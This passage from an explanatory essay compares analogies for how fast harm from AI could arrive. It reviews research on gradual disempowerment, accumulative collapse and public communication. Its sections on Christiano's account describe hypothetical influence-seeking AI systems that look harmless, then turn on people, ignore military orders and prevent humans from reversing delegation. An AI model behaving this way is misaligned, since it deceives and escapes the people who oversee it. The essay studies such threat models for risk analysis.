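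She also doubts that governments could rely on the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that they should avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. A government that considers one use of AI at a time will probably approve it, because the benefit is large and the added risk is tiny. Caution seems necessary only if the government considers all the uses together. Suppose that each of 200 uses adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of collapse. A government that refuses any use adding more than 1 percentage point would approve all 200, which together add 20 points. Vredenburgh is pessimistic about whether politicians will consider the uses together, given how short-sighted people have been about climate change.

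She wants researchers to develop stress tests for society's vulnerability to AI, similar to those central banks have used since the financial crisis to estimate how well banks would cope with a sudden shock. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would each monitor one sector and share its findings, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. Both proposals are meant to measure fragility before it leads to damage.

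### The point of no return

People might fail to stop a process that is visibly getting worse if it keeps weakening their capacity to respond. *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) calls this a disempowerment spiral, and gradual disempowerment is one case. Similarly, a criminal gang that is taking over a city intimidates witnesses and corrupts the police, which makes its next crimes harder to stop.

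The capacity to respond to threats can be divided into noticing a problem and working out what to do, carrying out the solution, and cooperating with others. Damage to one of these often leaves people less able to deal with other threats too. Untreated HIV damages the immune system, and patients can then die of infections that would otherwise have been minor. In the same way, a society weakened by AI might collapse because of a pandemic or a war that had nothing to do with AI.

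The point of no return usually comes well before the collapse. A company can lose too many key employees to keep a healthy culture long before it closes. People rarely know when they have passed this point, and they may find out only when they try something that used to work. A failing bank might be beyond rescue months before its customers queue outside.

Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt suspect that most existential risks, including most of those from AI, would involve a spiral of this kind, though they admit that they have no tight argument for it. If they are right, the suddenness of the ending matters less than the objection to the climate comparison implies, because it is during the slow part that people lose their chance to prevent the collapse. *Disempowerment spirals* therefore recommends paying less attention to how a catastrophe would end and more to catching problems early, while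 acting on them still takes little effort.

Harms that accumulate slowly may be difficult to catch early. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that investigators can copy and inspect a dangerous answer from a chatbot, but a gradual change in a user's judgement leaves no such record. If someone becomes more isolated while using an AI assistant, it is also hard to tell whether the assistant caused the isolation or the person turned to it because they were lonely. Li and colleagues think vivid catastrophes receive more attention because they are easier to imagine and communicate. The worry behind the objection is nearly the opposite, that people will fail to imagine a sudden catastrophe.

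### Christiano's whimper and bang

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes a slow loss of influence and a later breakdown.

Christiano calls the slow part "going out with a whimper". It happens because AI is better at pursuing goals that people can measure than goals they can't. It can more easily help police reduce reported crime than prevent crime, and more easily help investors become richer on paper than gain real control over resources. At first people notice the difference and correct the targets, but eventually the systems become too complicated to correct. The police then hide their failures, and investors own companies they cannot influence. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, since people really do get richer for a while. Countries that try to slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

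The sudden collapse requires AI systems that seek influence for themselves. They would at first be useful and look harmless, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Occasionally one might fail badly, for example if an automated company disappeared with the money. The larger danger comes once people depend on automation so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed together. Influence-seeking systems would then prioritize controlling the aftermath of a catastrophe over continuing to cooperate.

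Christiano expects the breakdown, or "bang", to start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The shock causes a few AI systems to fail, which creates conditions that other systems were not trained for, so those fail too. He also describes a quieter version in which military leaders give an order one day and find that it is ignored.

His account explains better than Kasirzadeh's why a collapse might be permanent. Survivors would have to rebuild in a world that still contained powerful AI systems they probably could not get rid of. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI employees. He said people would eventually be unable to reverse this, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI employee that did not want them to. However, anyone who doubts that AI systems will seek power has equal reason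 to doubt this explanation. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis does not depend on power-seeking AI, which makes it easier to accept, but it leaves open whether society could recover.

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano also expects people to understand the general danger well, but he expects its size to be hard to establish and precautions to be expensive. People might therefore wait for a clear warning before taking them. If they are good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one, and so remain unprepared.

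The length of the slow phase depends on how fast AI improves. Christiano assumes that companies have time to deploy AI across the economy before the breakdown. If progress is fast enough, he expects much the same problems to arise inside a single AI laboratory, and the result would look more like the usual story of a sudden takeover.

### Two listeners

Suppose two people hear that AI is like climate change, and AI later develops as Kasirzadeh or Christiano describes. The first thinks of climate change as steady warming and expects each AI failure to be a little worse than the last. This person would be right for years, and would probably grow more confident with each failure, until the collapse. The second thinks the climate can recover from a little warming but not from a lot, and so already knows that a system can absorb many small shocks and still fail.

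In the 2010 American survey, about a third of respondents chose the threshold picture and about a quarter the gradual one. The comparison may therefore suggest roughly the right pattern of harm to more people than the objection implies, though this depends largely on what they understand by a threshold. Someone thinking of ice sheets would expect far more time after the threshold is crossed than there is in Kasirzadeh's blackout.

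Nobody has calculated a threshold for AI, though people may also imagine that scientists know where it lies, as many did with the 1.5°C target. Under Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, the threshold would move, because the more resilience society loses, the smaller the shock that can bring it down.

Listeners who conclude that society should adapt would be less mistaken here than about a takeover, because adaptation directly reduces the risk if lost resilience makes collapse possible. Hospitals can keep staff who know how to work without AI, and cities can install backup power. In the model above, lowering *r* from 0.95 to 0.80 would cut the average number of failures from 20 to 5. But these measures have to be in place before the trigger, and Christiano warns that a large effort to depend less on machines could be very expensive. People who expect steady harm may see no reason to pay for backups they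 have never needed.

### Whether people would fight back

All these accounts depend on people failing to stop the build-up. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argued in August 2026 that this is their main weakness. He says that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes feedback that makes matters worse but leaves out feedback that would slow the process, and has little to say about organised resistance and conflict.

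He finds this implausible because new technology has often provoked revolt. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes and the 2023 strike by Hollywood writers, who demanded rules on its use. Jedlička imagines a later conflict between "AI loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their jobs or their autonomy. He also expects the outcome to differ between the United States, China and the European Union, whose institutions might absorb the shock to employment better.

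People could also react before AI causes the harm they fear. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a break in social life caused by the expectation of superhuman AI and strong enough to redirect its development. He compares the power of expectations to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. A forecast can also turn out wrong because it frightens people into preventing what it predicts. A tonne of carbon dioxide, by contrast, warms the atmosphere by the same amount whatever people believe about its effect.

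Jedlička somewhat overstates his case against Kasirzadeh. Kasirzadeh draws the accumulating risk as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries, and she mentions negative feedback that might eventually fail to contain the damage. Her scenario also includes protests, riots and wars, but he is right that conflict only makes things worse in it. Resistance to surveillance leads to more surveillance, and riots hasten the collapse. She doesn't describe a successful strike or an election that changes policy.

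As Jedlička acknowledges, Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolution, but they expect AI-enhanced security forces to keep it in check. Their account of why institutions serve people also suggests a limit to what his historical examples show. The Hollywood writers could put pressure on the studios because the studios needed scripts, but a strike by people whom AI has already replaced would put no such pressure on their former employers. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early on, when fewer people have a reason to join it. Jedlička also notes that revolts like those of the Luddites and the farm workers often had only a short-lived direct impact.

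Some losses might provoke no resistance. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people can, in principle, recognise a loss of economic or political power, but may not notice a change in their culture, because culture shapes what they want. Someone whose tastes had shifted along with AI-generated culture might feel content. This is a reasonable answer to Jedlička about culture, but it doesn't apply to people who have lost their jobs and know why.

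Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues appear to have published a reply. Jedlička's argument gives good reason to doubt that either process would run smoothly to its end, but it doesn't show that people would win. He says the outcome is indeterminate. A government that crushed a revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades. He also accepts that an AI takeover could happen whatever the public did, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out seemingly "out of the blue". In a society as fragile as the one Kasirzadeh describes, that unrest could itself trigger the collapse.

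## Ways to avoid suggesting the wrong pace

Anyone explaining AI risk has to decide which danger they mean before choosing a comparison. No single familiar danger matches the pace of a takeover, of gradual disempowerment and of the collapse Kasirzadeh describes, so any comparison will suggest the wrong pace to some listeners. Speakers can still choose which mistake to risk and how much to say to prevent it.

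### Keeping the climate comparison and stating the pace

The smallest change is to keep the climate comparison, name the similarity that matters and say outright how fast the harm could come:

> As with climate change, experts are warning us early, but once AI got out of control we might have only weeks to respond.

A listener would probably expect a long build-up followed by a short crisis. The drawback is that the speaker has to commit to a figure, and nobody has good evidence for choosing weeks rather than years.

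Experiments from the start of the Covid pandemic suggest that a short correction about pace can work. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) describes a March 2020 experiment in which Americans guessed the number of cases in the country on each of the past five days. Their guesses rose in almost a straight line and understated the real growth by 46%. In another experiment, half the participants first read three sentences explaining that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase, when cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses followed the true curve more closely, and they supported social distancing more than participants who had not read the correction.

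Working through the growth in steps helped even people who knew the rate. In a third experiment, everyone was told that cases were doubling every three days and then estimated the total 15 days ahead, after five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. People who had to write down an estimate for every third day gave final figures 173% higher than those who went straight to the answer, and they again supported restrictions more strongly. A speaker who thinks AI's share of important decisions is doubling every six months might therefore do better to go through the next few years one at a time than to state the rate.

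These results are also some of the best evidence that the expected pace of a harm affects which policies people support. But the instructions changed how many infections people expected as well as how quickly they would come. That may be why they affected support for distancing, whereas the German climate experiment made people expect abrupt change without making them more concerned. Covid was also in the news every day, and Lammers and colleagues suspect that this made people more ready to learn. According to *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, some attempts to teach people about exponential growth partly reduced the error, while others barely affected it. A German study, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, found that teaching reduced the error and raised support for Covid restrictions.

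None of these researchers tried to correct an impression that came from an analogy, and such impressions may be harder to correct. *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues, 1988) describes medical students who had learned about blood flow by comparing the circulation to household plumbing. In a rigid pipe under steady pressure, resistance to flow depends largely on the pipe's width. Blood vessels stretch, and the heart pushes the blood in pulses, so other forces matter too. The students had usually been taught about these forces, but many ignored them or treated them as another effect of width. The paper reports that such errors occurred even when teachers and textbooks stressed the limits of an analogy.

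The students did not believe that blood vessels were rigid, but they kept conclusions that depended on that false similarity. In the same way, a listener could accept that AI moves faster than the climate and still assume that scientists will have decades to settle their disagreements. Spiro and colleagues noticed the students' errors during open-ended discussions, mostly while studying other things, so it is hard to tell how much the plumbing analogy contributed to them.

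Speakers may therefore need to correct the conclusion as well as the pace, for example by adding that rules must be in place before anything goes wrong. *Changing Pre-Service Teachers' Beliefs About Self-Regulated Learning* suggests that analogies may work better alongside a text that names a misconception and refutes it. But these additions turn the climate comparison from a sentence into a paragraph, so it loses the brevity that was part of its appeal.

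### Climate tipping points

Someone who wants to stay with the climate could choose the part of it that is least gradual:

> AI could be like a climate tipping point, where little seems to change until it is too late to turn back.

Comparing AI risk to a climate tipping point conveys permanence, which Nadeau and colleagues suspect worries people more than speed does. The pace a listener infers would depend on which tipping point they think of. If they think of melting ice, the one Bellamy's British respondents knew best, they could easily expect generations of slow damage. That would be too slow for a takeover and probably for gradual disempowerment too. The comparison would also draw the speaker into the dispute among climate researchers over whether talk of tipping points helps.

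Termination shock is a less familiar and more sudden climate danger. Governments might one day cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the atmosphere while continuing to emit greenhouse gases. If a war or some other disaster stopped the spraying, much of the warming it had been masking would return quickly. *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the concern that governments might accept this arrangement because a breakdown was unlikely in any given year, and so turn a serious problem into a potentially existential one.

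Termination shock matches Christiano's breakdown well, since both happen when something people depend on suddenly fails. However, few listeners will have heard of termination shock, so the speaker would have to explain it before using it to explain anything about AI.

### Nuclear war and pandemics

The best-known alternative comes from a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. Hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it to say that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also signed it, five months before he compared AI to climate change.

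The comparison has broad appeal. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement in a July 2023 poll, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. But the signatories compared how much the dangers matter, not how fast they would happen, and the people who agreed may not have thought about pace at all. A speaker could make the pace explicit:

> Losing control of AI could be like a nuclear war, over before anyone has time to respond.

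Here a listener would expect the harm to take hours or days. A comparison to a pandemic would suggest months, with some early warning and a chance to slow the spread. That may better fit the swarm of AI agents that Amodei warned about.

In *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, February 2024), the security experts Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack object to equating AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack. They call the analogy "misleadingly simple" and trace it to the early Cold War, when people understood nuclear dangers less well than they do now. They fear it will revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous features of the arms race. They prefer to compare AI with nuclear winter, in which the damage spreads through global systems in complicated and uncertain ways, and argue that AI is already setting off such chains of disruption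 through disinformation, polarisation and synthetic media.

Nuclear winter better illustrates how harm could pass from one system to another, from the climate to harvests and from harvests to governments, but it illustrates pace less well. It starts with a war and the slow damage follows, whereas disinformation and polarisation have no such starting point. Kasirzadeh's scenario reverses the order, with years of slow damage before the sudden event. If AI systems did seize control within a week, the simple analogy that Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack reject would describe the speed fairly well.

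Treating a catastrophe as a matter of degree can be dangerous, as can all-or-nothing thinking. Researchers now study limited nuclear wars that might not be large enough to cause an irreversible nuclear winter. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear winter why study it now* (2026) raises the possibility that such scenarios make the use of nuclear weapons more likely, and asks whether a war below the threshold is possible, since any exchange could escalate. People who came to see loss of control over AI as a matter of degree might likewise decide that a little of it was acceptable.

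One form of all-or-nothing thinking has already reached AI policy. Hendrycks and colleagues have adapted the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a proposal in which rival powers deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to attack the infrastructure it needs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes the proposal in a review of 43 works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history.

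Hatz lists the usual criticisms of the analogy with nuclear weapons. AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and inspectors can count warheads more easily than they can monitor software. Governments also agreed that nuclear weapons were dangerous after seeing what one did to Hiroshima, but they don't yet agree about AI. This last difference affects what people learn about pace, because the world could still make rules after two cities were destroyed, whereas a successful AI takeover would leave nobody able to do so.

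She still defends the comparison, because researchers learn from the differences too. Toby Ord, for example, studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He concluded that an AI laboratory could not count on a secret lead, so it should not leave safety work until just before it builds a powerful system. A historian can draw this kind of lesson over many pages, but people who hear "like nuclear war" in a speech are more likely to remember the mushroom cloud than any such lesson.

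Comparing AI to nuclear war can also suggest the wrong timetable. Bostrom distinguishes "state risks", which threaten people for as long as they stay in a dangerous situation, from "transition risks", which people face while moving from one situation to another. Nuclear war is a state risk. If its probability is 1% a year, it adds up to about 40% over 50 years (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and no single year accounts for much of the total. Many people see superintelligence as a transition risk, with most of the danger falling within a few years and then passing if people align the system successfully. A listener who hears the nuclear comparison might expect a sudden catastrophe but assume that the world can live with the risk for decades, as it has with nuclear weapons.

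The danger from AI might not pass so neatly. The forum post on locked-in technology cites Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung's argument that alignment may be a long and messy effort, "less like curing polio than curing all disease". If so, the nuclear timetable would be more accurate.

### One slow comparison and one sudden one

A speaker who doesn't know how fast AI harm will come can use two comparisons to say so:

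> People could lose control of AI slowly, as with global warming, or within days, as in a nuclear war.

The listener should conclude that the pace is uncertain. If the speaker replaced "or" with "and then" and adjusted the rest of the wording, the two comparisons would instead describe a long decline that ends suddenly, as Christiano and Duvenaud expect.

Research on teaching gives this option some support. Spiro and colleagues recommend teaching a complicated subject with several analogies, each chosen to correct what an earlier one gets wrong. Drawing on later research, Richland and Zhao (2026) similarly write in *Relational Reasoning and Educational Applications* that a single concrete analogy can help students begin to understand something but is more likely to cause misunderstanding, while carefully aligned comparisons are particularly good at changing how students think. Climate change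 and nuclear war correct each other in this way. Climate change shows how sensible individual choices can add up to a shared harm, which nuclear war does not, and nuclear war shows that there may be no time to learn from mistakes.

However, the comparisons have to be aligned, and Richland and Zhao warn that learners do not always form the picture their teacher intended. Comparing several things also takes mental effort. A teacher can spend a lesson on the comparison and check what students understood, but a politician usually cannot. An audience that hears both comparisons might remember only the more comfortable one, or settle on something in between, such as a crisis that takes a year or two. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI. The experiment proposed earlier on the pace of AI harm could test it by adding a group that reads both comparisons.

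Policy writers have more room, so they can use a comparison to show how severe the harm could be and explain its pace separately. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) uses nuclear technology as one of three ways of looking at AI, to illustrate the risk of irreversible failure. It also stresses that AI spreads far more quickly than nuclear technology because copying a model is much easier than enriching uranium.

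### Describing the danger without a comparison

Some people who write about AI risk think that nearly all such comparisons do more harm than good. They complain that listeners mistake analogies for arguments, and that speakers often intend them as arguments. An analogy can suggest that someone has a detailed model of how AI will behave when nobody does.

Speakers also tend to choose the comparison that suits their conclusion. Someone who expects AI to turn on people might compare training it to raising a chimpanzee, which can be sweet when young and violent as an adult. Raising a golden retriever would suggest the opposite. Similarly, people who expect a takeover will think of nuclear war and people who expect society to adapt will think of the climate, but neither choice of comparison is evidence about AI. To use history as evidence, a speaker would have to collect all the relevant cases,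 including the inconvenient ones, and see how quickly each unfolded.

These critics accept analogies for explaining an idea, but otherwise they want people to discuss AI directly. A speaker could, for example, explain why an AI system might behave well until people could no longer stop it, which would mean that the harm came without warning. A listener can question each step of that argument.

The best reply is that a direct description of future AI also depends on a mental picture, because nobody can examine a system that does not exist yet. Calling a forecast a simple extrapolation assumes that change will be smooth, which people who fear a sudden takeover dispute. Most listeners also need a concrete image. Matthijs Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI supports part of this reply. He argues that an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, and that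 even a legal definition that makes no comparisons may affect how people see the technology.

For example, an American survey for the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) showed 250 people one of five short definitions of AI, all describing it as a way to identify patterns in large amounts of data. People scored better on questions about AI after reading a definition than before, and the two most effective definitions made them less inclined to describe AI as sentient. Every group read a definition, so some of the improvement could have come from answering the same questions twice.

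The result suggests that one sentence of plain description can teach people something. But the sentence was not neutral about danger, because someone who thinks of AI as a process for finding patterns in data will have trouble imagining it seizing control of anything, quickly or slowly. The definition suited the researchers' interest in biased decisions.

### Making the event vivid

A speaker could also skip comparisons and help people imagine the event happening to them. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses AI to do this. People answer questions about their lives, and the system writes the opening of a story in which a policy risk has become real for them. They then continue the story for six or seven minutes, accepting or rejecting the AI's suggestions as they type.

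The researchers tested it on two subjects, cuts to American science funding (1,007 people) and cyberattacks on satellites (894 people). Some participants wrote about their own lives, some read a story by an expert on the same subject, and the rest used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

| Effect of writing a personalised story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
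|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, compared with reading the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy, compared with reading the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The stories made both risks feel closer by about the same amount, but only the satellite story changed policy views substantially. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. If they are right, a story about losing control of AI might change more minds among people who have not yet taken a side. Participants answered immediately after the task, so the effect may not have lasted.

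Participants' comments suggest what could go wrong with a story about AI. Some found the satellite attack too much like "doomsday" to believe, and an AI takeover would be even harder to believe. Others became absorbed in their own predicament and thought less about policy, or said the story never explained how policy could have prevented the attack. But many discovered that they depended on satellites for things like card payments. A story about AI could reveal the same kind of hidden dependence, which is central to both gradual disempowerment and Christiano's breakdown.

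The method suits sudden events best, because a person can easily imagine one terrible day. The writer could convey a slow loss of influence by setting the story near the end of the process, on an ordinary day in 2040 when someone appeals against a decision and finds that no human has the power to change it. The writer would still have to tell the participant whether the process took five years or fifty. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that a system like theirs could make an invented risk feel as personal as a real one, and it could presumably do the same for an invented pace.
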